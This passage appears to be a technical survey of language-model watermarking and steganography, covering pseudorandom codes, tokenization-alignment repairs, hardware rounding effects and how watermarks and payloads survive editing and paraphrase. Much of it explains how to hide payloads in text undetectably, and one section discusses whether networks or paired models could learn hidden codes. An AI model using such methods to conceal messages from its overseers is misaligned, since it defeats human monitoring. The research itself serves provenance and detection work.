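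Their theorem gives an undetectable watermark that survives a fixed share of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even when an editor chooses them to erase the mark. It rests on a weaker assumption than Christ and Gunn's: that certain functions depending on only a few input bits still look random. But it needs a vocabulary that grows polynomially with the desired security, and a text whose entropy is a fixed share of the maximum for that vocabulary. Some entropy requirement is unavoidable, because if only a tiny share of the tokens involved any choice, an editor could overwrite those and erase the mark.

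A "fixed share" can be very small. The theorem requires the text to have more than 6α times the maximum entropy, where α is a parameter. If α is 0.1 and codewords have 1,000 symbols, the entropy must exceed 60% of the maximum, the proof covers fewer than one edit per 2,400 tokens, and the vocabulary must have at least 10⁹⁸ entries. The model that Wang and colleagues tested has a vocabulary of 152,064 entries. A smaller α lowers the entropy requirement but makes the other two conditions harder to meet. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating runs of tokens as single symbols, but each symbol in this example would need 19 tokens, and changing any one of them would change the symbol. Better proofs may improve these numbers considerably.

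*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) describes a way to return to a binary alphabet. It uses a shared secret key to shuffle the positions and symbols of an ordinary code, and the resulting code withstands a fixed share of edits. The method relies on the less established assumption that noisy codewords look random after the shuffling, which is false if only the positions are shuffled.

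Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, return to Christ and Gunn's assumptions and allow anyone to encode. They explain that the usual markers for restoring alignment are hard to hide because fixed markers would repeat from text to text, and random ones would have to reach the decoder, which already requires a hidden code that survives edits. They instead use a random walk to stretch a string by repeating some of its bits. With the walk fixed in the key, k edits become at most about k² flipped bits with reasonable probability, which a code for flipped bits can then correct.

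Because of the squaring, the share of edits that the binary version tolerates shrinks toward zero as the transmitted length grows. If the limit were √n, the code would handle 100 edits in 10,000 bits (1%) but only 1,000 in a million (0.1%). But the binary version is efficient, with a payload close to half the transmitted length. Larger alphabets of a fixed size bring the payload close to the full length, though the tolerated share of edits still shrinks toward zero. Tolerating a fixed share again requires an alphabet that grows with the security level. Huang and colleagues set no entropy threshold for text, but they note that a larger alphabet needs more entropy and a more redundant code needs longer or higher-entropy texts.

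### Do the guarantees reach ordinary texts?

*New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) treats the watermarked model as a corrupting channel because sampling gets some of the code's binary digits wrong. Christ and Gunn prove that if a text has more than c bits of entropy per digit, sampling almost never gets more than a fraction ½ − c²/16 of them wrong. Wang and colleagues wrote each token as 18 digits. With one bit of entropy per token, the proof would guarantee only that the error rate stays below 49.98%. The actual rate may be much lower, but a guarantee this close to the 50% expected from guessing is of little use for a text of ordinary length.

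The text also has to be much longer than the codeword. For a code that corrects 49% errors, Christ and Gunn's theorem requires 0.4L + 2.8n bits of entropy in a passage of L digits with n-digit codewords. Even if every digit carried a full bit of entropy, the passage would need to be nearly five codewords long.

Wang and colleagues tried the scheme on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, with three positions per check. They varied the temperature, a setting that increases entropy when raised, because unlikely tokens become more probable. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the decoder could not detect the watermark even in unedited text. At 1.4, it detected 60% of the watermarks, but the text began to mix languages. At 1.6 and 1.8, detection improved further, but the text became nearly unreadable.

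The formula for parity checks implies that a decoder with three positions per check needs an error rate below about 22%. Even in the tests at temperature 1.8, the rate was 20%, half of which came from the encoder's deliberate errors. The same kind of code works in images, where the error rate was only 7.4%, because an image generator starts from random noise that can hold the codeword directly. For text, the main obstacle is the shortage of entropy.

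This result covers only one model and one way of turning tokens into digits. Christ and Gunn mention assigning a single bit to each token, which would avoid spreading a token's entropy over 18 digits but would leave only 1,024 bits of code. Strong concealment would also require longer codes. Wang and colleagues calculate that a code needs more than 2²⁴ bits to resist their removal attack at the standard security level, where the attacker must perform about 2¹²⁸ operations. By their generous count of 32 bits per token, that is over half a million tokens, or 16 times the output limit of GPT-4.1.

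Paraphrase is even harder to withstand. Huang and colleagues list it among the changes that edit errors model, but it differs from random edits in how much it changes and where. Suppose sampling gets 40% of the bits wrong, and a paraphraser keeps 30% of the words in place and replaces the rest with words whose bits are equally likely to be right or wrong. The combined error rate is 47%. This is below one half, so a long enough code could in theory survive. But in the code with 17,510 three-position checks, a damaged codeword would pass only about two more checks than a random string, while the chance variation is 66 checks. Reliable detection would take roughly 340 million checks.

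That calculation also assumes that the surviving words stay aligned. Christ and Gunn's theorem for deletions requires each deletion to be independent of the others, but a paraphraser drops whole phrases, merges sentences and changes their order. Swapping the two halves of a 1,000-word text keeps every word, yet it can count as 1,000 edits (500 deletions and 500 insertions). Golowich and Moitra intend their guarantee for "honest" or "lazy" editors, such as someone improving an article or a student with an essay due soon.

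Hiding the message in the text's meaning could make the problem easier. Alrabiah and colleagues point out that edits become substitutions if the code is applied to a representation of the content with a fixed number of components. Image watermarks already work this way. A text version would need a representation that stays nearly the same when the wording changes.

### Could a network learn such a code?

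None of these papers trained a network to run a pseudorandom code, so whether one could do so must be inferred from the mathematics. Even the three-position code for 1,024 tokens has a key with more than 52,000 position numbers and an 18,432-bit mask. The encoder must prepare a codeword in which thousands of parities are even, then keep track of its place while writing. An occasional wrong parity would do little harm, because the decoder would treat it as one more flipped bit, but losing its place would be far worse because it would cause desynchronization.

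A network would probably not learn the checks from examples alone. Golowich and Moitra's construction can rest on the assumption that no efficient algorithm learns a noisy parity over a few unknown positions from random examples. Ordinary training is an efficient algorithm, so if the assumption holds for a given code, a network trained on its codewords without the key should fail to learn the checks.

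Two models trained together have an easier task because they can develop their own code. But a parity check doesn't help until the decoder uses all of its positions. In a three-position check, any two positions contain an even number of 1s exactly half the time, just as in a random string. Training that improves a network in small steps would therefore have little to build on until the decoder had found all three. A second copy of a bit, by contrast, can help as soon as the decoder begins to use it. Training therefore seems more likely to produce repetition or some other simple redundancy, which an observer could find by comparing positions. Nothing in training would favor a better-hidden code unless it also penalized visible patterns.

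## What errors arise when nobody alters the text?

### Draws that miss the intended bit

Range coding avoids sampling errors because its decoder recomputes the model's probabilities and can skip positions that offered no choice. In other schemes, the decoder does not run the model and cannot identify those positions. The encoder then has to place code bits there too, and many of them are wrong.

*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) describes a scheme of this kind that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It treats each token as a series of binary choices. For each choice, the secret key and the payload bit determine a number u between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. If the model's probability of writing 1 is p, the encoder writes 1 when u is at most p and 0 otherwise.

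The decoder tries both values of the payload bit and computes the u that each would have produced at each position. It then adds ln(1/u) to that value's score for every 1 in the text and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. The score averages 1 per position for the wrong value and 1 + 0.69H(p) for the right one, where H(p) is the entropy of the choice in bits. A forced choice has zero entropy, so it doesn't help the decoder tell the two values apart.

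Scores vary a lot from one position to the next, so the decoder keeps adding scores until one total is clearly higher than chance would explain, then starts on the next bit. With a margin of three standard deviations, this takes about 19 positions if each has one bit of entropy, but about 1,900 if each has a tenth of a bit. Chance variation grows with the square root of the number of positions, so a tenfold drop in entropy requires a hundred times as much text.

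Zamir uses less text by lowering the margin, so the decoder sometimes picks the wrong total. An error-correcting code then fixes these errors. The encoder also has what information theorists call feedback, because it can run the decoder on its own output. It can immediately see which bits came out wrong and choose the next symbol accordingly.

Zamir's code uses three symbols instead of two. A third symbol can help if, for example, it means "delete the last bit". If the payload starts with 101 and the decoder has read 11, the encoder sends the delete symbol and then tries the 0 again. Every correct symbol brings the decoded string one step closer to the payload, and every error sets it back one step. At a 20% error rate, the string gains 0.6 correct bits per symbol on average, so a 128-bit payload takes about 213 symbols. Feedback cannot raise the capacity of a channel with independent errors,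 as Shannon proved in 1956, but it allows much simpler codes.

Zamir also designed the code so that the first part of a text carries the first part of the payload. An ordinary block code mixes the payload bits across the whole block, so a text that ends early may deliver none of them. In Zamir's example, Llama 2 wrote an email asking a professor for an easier exam, and about 150 words of it carried the user's two initials.

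Fleshman tested this approach with 32-bit payloads in comments on news articles, allowing up to 32 comments per payload. The decoder recovered 99.5% of payloads from Llama's tokens, 92% from Gemma's and 60% from those of Qwen, whose text has little entropy. The scheme delivered only 0.024 bits per token with Llama and 0.002 with Qwen.

Feedback covers only the errors that an encoder can predict, which excludes deliberate rewriting. In Fleshman's test, it also failed to prevent an error that occurs when nobody alters the text. The decoder's success rate fell from 99.5% to 78.5% when it had to work from Llama's posted text instead of the original tokens, because it split some words into different tokens.

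### One word, two splits

*Addressing Segmentation Ambiguity in Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Nozaki and Murawaki, 2022) gives the example of "unusable". Suppose each token carries two bits, and the writer's model generates "un", "us" and "able" to send 01, 10 and 11. The reader's tokenizer splits the finished word into "un" and "usable". The first token still gives 01, but "usable" may stand for 00. The reader then gets 0100 instead of 011011, and all later bits are two places too early. The reader's model also has different tokens as context for the next word, which changes its probabilities and possibly the bits that each candidate represents.

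The model seldom generates a word as a nonstandard sequence of tokens, because the tokenizer nearly always split the word the standard way during training. But a single nonstandard split can ruin the rest of a payload, so the risk grows with the length of the text.

Nozaki and Murawaki made the early measurements with medium-sized GPT-2 models and 64-bit payloads, which took about 25 tokens each. In November, *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) tested newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on longer texts. The table shows the share of texts that failed without repair.

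| Language | About 25 tokens (2022) | 128 tokens (2026) | 512 tokens (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.18% | 3.8% | 5 of 30 |
| Russian | 3.89% | – | – |
| Chinese | – | 11.2% | 16 of 30 |
| Japanese | 6.25% | 12.0% | 19 of 30 |

Japanese and Chinese have no spaces to mark where words end, and Russian words take many forms. The newer failure rates are higher mainly because the texts are longer. English texts failed at a rate of about 0.05% per token in 2022 and 0.03% in 2026, but the models and test conditions differed, so this comparison is rough.

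Decoding failed for 162 of Jiang's 1,800 texts of 128 tokens. In 133 of them (82%), the decoder finished normally but returned wrong bits without warning. In the other 29, it stopped at a token that was not among its candidates. A checksum, a few extra bits computed from the payload, would expose most silent failures.

The writer could also run the decoder before sending and replace any text that fails. But this would remove some texts the model would normally write, and a careful observer might eventually notice their absence. At 512 tokens, the writer would have to discard more than half of the Chinese and Japanese texts.

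### Why redundancy in the same text can backfire

Nozaki and Murawaki concluded that adding an error-correcting code to the payload would help little, because one wrong split affects every later token. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion.

Suppose a writer sends a payload three times in a row, and the reader loses alignment right after the first copy. The first copy is intact, but each bit read from the other two has only a half chance of being right. A majority vote gets a bit wrong when both later copies have it wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, whereas the first copy alone would have given no errors.

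An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are scattered or concentrated in a few texts that lost alignment. Qi and colleagues found that 2.67% of payload bits were wrong in English texts by Llama 2 when the model chose among 256 candidates for each token. If these errors were scattered, three-copy voting would reduce them to about 0.2%. But a text that loses alignment at a random point has about a quarter of its bits wrong on average, so the 2.67% could also mean that one text in nine lost alignment and the others had no errors.

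Redundancy across several texts is more promising, because the decoder starts over with each text. If a checksum identifies which texts failed, the reader can treat them as erasures. At Jiang's 12% failure rate for Japanese, this would leave a capacity of 88%. With 512-token texts, 19 failures in 30 would leave only 37%. Preventing the loss of alignment is usually more efficient.

### Keeping the tokens aligned

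Suppose a model's candidates for the next token are "any" (10%), "anything" (15%), "anyone" (15%) and "some" (60%). This choice has 1.60 bits of entropy. Because "any" is a prefix of "anything" and "anyone", a reader who sees "anything" cannot be sure whether the writer's model generated it as one token or two.

The simplest repair is to remove "any" from the list. Nozaki and Murawaki removed every candidate that was a prefix of another, and had the reader match candidates step by step instead of using the standard tokenizer. This eliminated all failures and reduced the payload by only 4% in English and 8% in Japanese. But removing candidates changes the model's probabilities, and the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell generated text from human text rose from 88.2% to 91.5% in English.

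Later versions remove as little probability as possible, but Jiang's measurements imply that an observer who has the model could still detect them easily. Over 128 English tokens, the evidence would typically favor a hidden message by tens of thousands to one.

Qi and colleagues' SyncPool keeps the probabilities intact. It puts "any", "anything" and "anyone" into one group with a combined probability of 40%. The payload determines whether the writer uses this group or "some", and random numbers shared by the writer and reader determine the word within the group. The reader can repeat that second choice, so both sides stay aligned. But the choice of word within a group no longer carries any payload, which leaves 0.97 bits in the example.

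Groups can also become very large. In Llama's vocabulary, a bare space is a token and a prefix of nearly every English word token, so when it is among the candidates, most of the words end up in the same group.

Jiang's method, coin projection, uses shared random numbers only to decide where a token ends. In the example, "any" accounts for a quarter of its group's probability, so a weighted coin selects it a quarter of the time. If it is selected, the candidates are "any" (40%) and "some" (60%). Otherwise, they are "anything" (20%), "anyone" (20%) and "some" (60%). In both cases, no candidate is a prefix of another. On average over many coin flips, every word keeps its original probability and the choice carries 1.27 bits of the payload.

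Coin projection still loses capacity even when the ambiguity is very unlikely to arise. After "I'll call you this", Llama-3.1-8B has only a 2 in 100,000 chance of writing "week" and then "end" as separate tokens. But choosing whether to stop at "week" accounts for 0.21 of the 3.48 bits available at that step, and coin projection loses all 0.21 bits. Jiang proved that this loss is unavoidable for any method that keeps the probabilities exact, never fails with any model, and runs the model only on the tokens it has written. The encoder must decide where the token ends before it has generated the text that would resolve the ambiguity.

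*ReTokSync* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that a text never contain errors. After adding each token, its encoder splits the text again as the reader will. If, for example, "any" and "thing" have merged into "anything", the encoder adopts the reader's version, checks which bits the reader will extract, and continues from there. A loss of alignment then causes only a few wrong bits. The paper reports bit error rates of 0.03% to 0.08% in English and 0.06% to 0.20% in Chinese.

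The encoder can identify exactly where these errors are, so it needs no general-purpose code to repair them. After every ten texts, it sends a list of corrections in an extra text protected by SyncPool. The lists averaged 10 to 30 bits, and the reader recovered every payload. Like Zamir's scheme, this method uses feedback, but it applies it to tokenization. Jiang points out one drawback, which is that the probabilities differ slightly from an ordinary model's, because after a merge the encoder continues from "anything", whereas an ordinary model would continue from the two tokens it wrote.

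The table compares the repairs on Jiang's full-vocabulary tests. The language columns show the share of the available entropy that each method turned into payload, relative to the same system without a repair. The last row is the method from *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, which runs the model on several possible splits of the text at once.

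| Repair | Bits in the example | English | Japanese | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing tokens | 1.25 | 91% | 88% | Changes the probabilities |
| SyncPool | 0.97 | 14% | 34% | Very low capacity |
| Coin projection | 1.27 | 92% | 93% | Loses the choice of where tokens end |
| ReTokSync | 1.60 | 99% | 100% | Needs extra texts for corrections |
| Following several splits | 1.60 | 99% | 99% | Runs the model more than four times per token |

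Tokenization ambiguity is therefore largely solved for designed steganography when the text arrives unchanged. The best method depends on whether the writer can send correction texts or use more computation.

### When two computers disagree about the probabilities

All of these repairs assume that the reader can reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, but rounding differences prevent this. Fleshman ran the same model on two kinds of graphics chip and found that the probabilities differed by 0.8% to 1.4% per token in total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two lists identical. Differences of the same size appeared on a single chip between generating a text token by token and scoring it in one pass.

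Such small differences are enough to ruin arithmetic coding, because an error in a boundary grows relative to the range as the range shrinks. After seven bits, the range is 1/128 of its original size, or about 0.8%, so an error of 1% in an early boundary is larger than the whole range. This fits Fleshman's finding that decoding went wrong after five to seven correct bits, even with the same model and chip.

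Discop, another scheme from the same family, arranges the entire vocabulary in a tree according to probability. A tiny change in a rare word's probability can rearrange the tree and send the decoder down the wrong path.

Both schemes decoded every payload when the reader repeated the writer's computation exactly, one token at a time on the same type of chip. Under nearly every other condition, they failed almost completely. A learned code that a model reads directly from the words should avoid this problem because the reader does not need to reconstruct the writer's probabilities. However, trained models also make errors in executing the code.

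More precise arithmetic helps only if both sides use it. With 64-bit numbers throughout, arithmetic coding worked across both chips, but a reader using 32-bit numbers recovered at most 0.5% of payloads. The 64-bit version also generated text 2.5 to 5.5 times slower per token than Fleshman's own scheme. Most models run at lower precision, so an observer with enough comments could notice the difference.

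Fleshman's scheme, STEALTH, is designed to tolerate disagreement between the two sides. The key generates a random number E for each candidate token, and the encoder picks the token with the smallest E/p, where p is the token's probability. Because E is drawn from an exponential distribution, each token is picked exactly as often as it would be in ordinary sampling.

Suppose "short" and "brief" each have a probability of 40%, and their random numbers are 0.50 and 0.80. Dividing each random number by its word's probability gives 1.25 and 2.00, and the writer picks "short" because it has the lower result. A reader whose model gives 39% and 41% gets 1.28 and 1.95 and picks the same word. If the random numbers were 0.50 and 0.51, the writer would still pick "short", but the reader would pick "brief". The choices can differ only when the results are close, and an error at one position has no effect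 on the next.

STEALTH splits a 32-bit payload and a 16-bit checksum into 12 four-bit chunks, and each chunk helps determine the random numbers for certain words in the text. The decoder guesses a chunk, recomputes the random numbers and checks whether those words win their races. Nearly all of them win or narrowly lose if the guess is right, but they win only by chance if it is wrong. Each chunk's random numbers also depend on all the earlier chunks, so a wrong guess makes every later chunk fit badly too. The decoder keeps the 16 best partial guesses as it goes, so it has a chance to recover from an early mistake.

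This design also limits the damage from tokenization. STEALTH numbers positions by bytes of text instead of tokens. If "hel" and "lo" merge into "hello", the decoder finds one possibly wrong token and one missing, but everything after them stays in place. The result is a flip and an erasure instead of a shift, so the code can repair it.

The table shows results for three model families, with 200 payloads per condition. The STEALTH decoder always scored the text in one pass.

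| Reader's setup | Arithmetic coding | Discop | Tokens that flip in STEALTH | Tokens STEALTH needs to deliver every payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip, text scored in one pass | 0% | 0.5–1.5% | 0.9–1.2% | 132–156 |
| Different chip | 0% | 0% | about 1% | 96–180 |
| Model compressed to 4-bit numbers | 0% | 0% | 8–12% | 144–204 |
| Smaller model of the same family | 0% | 0% | 24–37% | 252–384 |

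STEALTH worked even when the reader used a model from another company with a different tokenizer, although some payloads then took up to 756 tokens. This robustness reduces capacity. With 256-bit payloads, STEALTH carried 0.37 to 0.43 bits per token, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for arithmetic coding under perfect conditions. It uses only about 40% of the text's entropy for payload and the rest for redundancy.

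The writer still has to decide how much redundancy to add. Fleshman's encoder stopped soon after its own model could decode the text. Readers with the same setup recovered every payload, but those with smaller models recovered only 42% to 87.5% of them. The encoder's check did not cover the additional flips on the reader's side. A writer who knows which model the reader has can check the text with that model. Otherwise, the writer has to add more text as a safety margin.

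## How much of a watermark survives editing and paraphrase?

A reader with a smaller model may misjudge a third of the tokens, but the text still contains the words the writer chose. Editing and paraphrase remove some of those words. Watermark researchers have measured this damage in detail, and the results depend heavily on whether the watermark only needs to be detected or also carries a payload.

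### The green-list watermark

Many later watermarks follow the design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bias to the score of every green token. The detector has the key, so it can recreate the lists and count green tokens without running the model.

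Suppose each list holds half the vocabulary. A bias of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If green tokens had 50% of the probability before, they now have 88%. But if the text so far is "The capital of France is", the model may give "Paris" a probability of 99%. If "Paris" is red, the green tokens' share rises only from 1% to about 7%, so the bias seldom changes the token when the model is nearly certain of it.

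An unmarked text of n tokens has n/2 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The detector's score for a text with g green tokens is

z = (g − n/2) / (√n/2).

An unmarked text of 288 tokens has 144 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. A marked text with 202 green tokens (70%) scores 6.8 standard deviations above that average. Fewer than 1% of unmarked texts reach 165 green tokens, so a detector with a 1% false-positive target can use 165 as its threshold.

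Replacing a token also affects the reading of the next one, whose green list depends on it. If an editor replaces 20% of the tokens at random, a token and the one before it both survive in 64% of positions. The other positions are green only half the time, so the green share falls from 70% to about 63% and the score from 6.8 to 4.3, which is still easy to detect. If the lists depended on the three previous tokens, only 41% of positions would survive intact, and the score would fall to 2.8. But when the list depends on only one previous token, the same list follows every "the", which can make the text repetitive.

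### Why a yes-or-no answer outlasts a payload

A zero-bit detector combines the evidence from all 288 tokens. If a scheme divides those tokens evenly among the bits of a 32-bit payload, each bit gets nine. The evidence for each bit is then weaker than the zero-bit detector's by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. The table assumes that the same share of tokens agrees with the mark in both cases and that the reader takes a majority vote for each payload bit.

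| Tokens that agree with the mark | Zero-bit detection at 1% false positives | Bit accuracy with 32 bits | Exact match with 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | nearly 100% | 98% | 53% |
| 70% | nearly 100% | 90% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 84% | 73% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 55% | 23% | 62% | 1 in 4 million |

At 60% agreement, the detector still catches most marked texts, but the payload is practically never intact. Detection is easier because it has only two possible answers, while recovering the payload means picking the right user number out of 4.3 billion. A company that already suspects one user can also use a yes-or-no test, by counting the tokens that agree with that user's number across all 288 readings.

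Even with pooling, the detector misses three in four marked texts at 55% agreement. Catching more of them requires longer texts or a stronger mark.

### Detection after a language model rewrites the text

*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested zero-bit watermarks on short texts of up to 256 tokens or 12 sentences. The texts came from two models, Mistral Small 3.1 and Nemotron Nano, each given two collections of prompts. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote whole texts, following either a plain instruction or a stricter one to avoid the original words and phrases. It also translated texts into Chinese and back. The table gives the range of detection rates across the four combinations of model and prompts, at a 1% false-positive rate.

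| Watermark | Unedited | Plain rewrite | Rewrite avoiding the original words | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 56–78% | 27–46% | 54–67% |
| SynthID-Text | 99–100% | 24–44% | 10–25% | 13–53% |
| SemStamp | 95–97% | 29–50% | 17–40% | 55–64% |
| PMark | 96–98% | 24–52% | 28–58% | 45–77% |
| SAMark | 94–99% | 78–93% | 73–90% | 82–88% |

All five work almost perfectly on unedited text, so these drops measure the damage from rewriting. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's system from 2024, gives candidate tokens keyed random scores and uses a tournament to choose the token for each position. It preserves the model's own probabilities on average, but it lost more of its signal than the green list in nearly every test. The green list was more robust, but GPT-4.1-mini consistently ranked its texts below unmarked ones.

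Detection survives paraphrase better than a payload does because it pools the evidence from all the tokens. The green list was still detected in 64% of Mistral's book summaries after a plain rewrite, which corresponds to an average score of about 2.7. If the same tokens had carried a 32-bit payload with the same strength, bit accuracy would have been about 68%, and only one text in 200,000 would have delivered the payload intact.

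Watermarks should be easier to detect in longer texts, because the average score grows with the square root of the length. The stricter rewrite reduced detection of the green-list watermark in these summaries to 34%. If rewriting does the same damage per token in longer texts, detection should reach about 65% at 512 tokens and 94% at 1,024. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but the same method predicts 61% detection at a 5% false-positive rate, close to the 60% that Huo and colleagues observed. Actual detection may be lower if a paraphraser changes longer passages more heavily.

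### Marks in the meaning of sentences

SemStamp, PMark and SAMark carry the watermark in the meaning of each sentence. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The watermark program generates many candidate sentences and keeps one whose numbers fall in a secret "green" region. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning should usually stay in the same region.

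In SemStamp, the region depends on the previous sentence, and in PMark, on the sentence's place in the text. A paraphraser who merges or reorders sentences therefore makes the detector check them against the wrong regions. SAMark uses one region for the whole text:

1. The key defines two directions in the space of embeddings. For each text, the program randomly chooses one side of each direction.
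2. For every sentence, the model writes 64 candidates. The program discards those on the wrong side of either direction and favors those far from the boundary.
3. The detector computes the embeddings of the finished sentences, infers the chosen sides by adding up all the sentences' values, and measures how consistently the sentences fall on those sides.

Preferring candidates far from the boundary helps because a paraphrase moves each embedding slightly. In one test with the stricter rewrite, this preference raised detection from 67% to 93%.

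SAMark takes a lot of computation, because the model generates about 47 tokens for every token in the finished text. The evidence on text quality is inconsistent. With Mistral on web texts, GPT-4.1-mini judged SAMark's version better than the unmarked one in 82% of pairs and worse in 5%, but when it ranked all the methods together, it placed SAMark slightly below unmarked text. The robustness results are more consistent across models, but they cover only one embedding model and one paraphraser.

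SAMark sends no payload. Its choice of sides could in principle carry two bits, repeated in every sentence, and Huo and colleagues suggest dividing the space into more regions to carry more. But with two directions, a 12-sentence text would give only a few dozen readings, so a 32-bit payload would get little of the repetition that makes the zero-bit mark robust.

### Two ways to spread a payload over a text

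Most multi-bit watermarks use position allocation, which Yoo and colleagues introduced in a scheme called MPAC. The key and the preceding tokens determine which payload bit each new token encodes. The program favors the green list if that bit is 0 and the red list if it is 1. The decoder groups the tokens by payload bit and decides each bit by majority vote.

Random selection divides the tokens unevenly among the payload bits. In a 300-token text with a 32-bit payload, each bit gets about nine votes on average, but one or two typically get four or fewer. Those bits are more likely to be decoded wrongly, and one wrong bit prevents an exact match.

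*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes binomial encoding, in which every token carries evidence about every bit of the payload. The key assigns each candidate token a random string of bits as long as the payload, and the program favors tokens whose strings agree with the payload in many places. If the payload is 010, for example, "short" might get the string 011 and "brief" might get 101. The program then favors "short", because its string agrees with the payload in two places and the string for "brief" agrees in none. The decoder looks up the string of every token in the text and takes a majority vote for each of the 32 bits of the payload.

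Binomial encoding gives each bit far more votes than position allocation does, but each vote is much weaker. Suppose every choice is between two equally likely words and the program always picks the better one. About 55% of the 300 votes on each bit are then right with binomial encoding, compared with 75% of about nine votes with position allocation. Bit accuracy is about 95% either way, so spreading the votes does not create information by itself. Gloaguen and colleagues prove only that involving every bit at every position never has to be worse. Their tests show an advantage in practice, and the even distribution of votes probably contributes to it.

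They also built a version that uses feedback, like Zamir's scheme. Its encoder tracks the votes so far and favors tokens that add votes to bits whose correct value is behind. This often raises the exact-match rate in unedited text, but it leaves many bits with narrow majorities that a few edits can overturn.

### What happens to 32 bits

Gloaguen and colleagues compared seven schemes on answers of 250 to 350 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B. Each scheme hid random 32-bit payloads in 1,000 answers, with settings that barely changed text quality. GPT-5-mini did the paraphrasing. The table gives bit accuracy, and a dash marks a value that the paper shows only in a graph. The binomial row is for the version with feedback.

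| Scheme | Unedited | 10% of words deleted | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | – | 70.7% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| BiMark | 76.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 56.4% | 53.9% | 52.0% | 50.4% |
| MC2Mark | 76.2% | 66.4% | 60.8% | 57.1% | 54.0% | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| MPAC | – | 60.9% | 57.2% | 54.4% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| StealthInk | 67.8% | 60.6% | 56.9% | 54.6% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 50.7% |
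| MirrorMark | 69.9% | 53.9% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| RSBH | – | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Replacing words with synonyms gave results within about two percentage points of deleting the same share of words. The exact match rate was almost zero for every scheme after only 10% of the words changed. Even the best bit accuracy in the table, 70.7%, leaves little for error correction to recover, because by the capacity formula for flipped bits, 32 bits read at that accuracy carry only about four bits of information in total.

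After paraphrase, no scheme is clearly better than guessing. With 32,000 payload bits per scheme, 50.9% accuracy would be slightly more than chance would explain if all readings were independent. But in a second table of results for the same schemes, Gloaguen and colleagues report 50.1% for MC2Mark and 50.9% for BiMark, so differences of this size mean little.

BiMark, MC2Mark, MirrorMark and StealthInk delivered at most 0.2% of their payloads intact before any editing, so editing could barely lower their exact match rates. Their bit accuracy did fall, and MirrorMark's fell fastest, from two points above StealthInk's before editing to almost seven points below it after 10% deletion.

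The binomial scheme started from a higher delivery rate. In a separate test with a narrower choice of tokens, it delivered 40% of 32-bit payloads intact in unedited text of nearly normal quality. Payload size also matters a great deal before editing, since the scheme delivered 97% of eight-bit payloads intact with a similar limit on quality loss.

These figures all apply only when the decoder receives a marked text. Most decoders would still return 32 bits from a human-written text. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore propose counting a payload bit only if it is correct and statistically significant at the 1% level. With moderately strong marks and 20% of words deleted, the binomial scheme without feedback recovered 43% of its bits by this standard, compared with 14% for MPAC. After paraphrase, both recovered less than 1%.

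### Why the scheme with error correction came last

RSBH, by Qu and colleagues, is the only scheme in the table with an error-correcting code, and it has the lowest bit accuracy after 10% deletion. But it was already failing in unedited text, where it delivered only 4.8% of payloads intact when the sampler had fewer tokens to choose from and quality stayed close to normal. Its low accuracy after deletion is therefore weak evidence against error correction.

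RSBH's design explains why a weak mark hurts it so much. It divides the 32 bits into four segments of eight and adds two redundant segments, so the decoder can repair one wrong segment. In a 300-token text, each of the six segments gets about 50 tokens. The decoder tries all 256 possible values of a segment and picks the one that makes the most tokens green.

The highest-scoring of the 255 wrong values makes about 35 of the 50 tokens green by chance. The right value therefore needs about 70% green tokens to have an even chance of being chosen. If the mark is weak and only 60% are green, the right value is chosen about one time in ten. A wrong value has half its bits wrong on average, so bit accuracy is about 55%. Position allocation with nine votes per bit would give 73% at the same strength. The error-correcting code can't help, because it needs at least five of the six segments to be correct.

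RSBH does much better with a stronger mark. In *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured 89.4% bit accuracy for RSBH on unedited text, with a green-list bias of 2 and 500 tokens. MPAC's average was almost the same, at 89.2%, but RSBH's results varied nearly twice as much between payloads, which would be expected if whole segments succeed or fail together. The low scores in the larger comparison are therefore weak evidence about whether error correction protects a readable payload from editing.

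### Stronger marks and milder paraphrasers

Other tests have found much higher accuracy after changes to the text. *StealthInk* reports results for 24-bit payloads in 300-token texts by Llama 2 7B. One test pasted unmarked writing over 30% of each text. Others paraphrased the texts with DIPPER and PEGASUS, two older specialized models, at a low strength setting.

| Scheme | Unedited | 30% replaced by pasting | DIPPER | PEGASUS |
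|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthInk | 92.0% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 57.0% |
| MPAC | 96.3% | 90.8% | 61.1% | 59.4% |
| RSBH | 99.9% | 99.9% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Cycle-Shift | 66.1% | 51.9% | 41.6% | 42.4% |

RSBH withstood pasting almost perfectly, but its watermark was extremely strong. In a related test with 200-token texts, it raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, from 8 to 43. The StealthInk scheme avoids such distortion by doubling the probabilities of some tokens and setting others to zero in a way that averages out over many texts.

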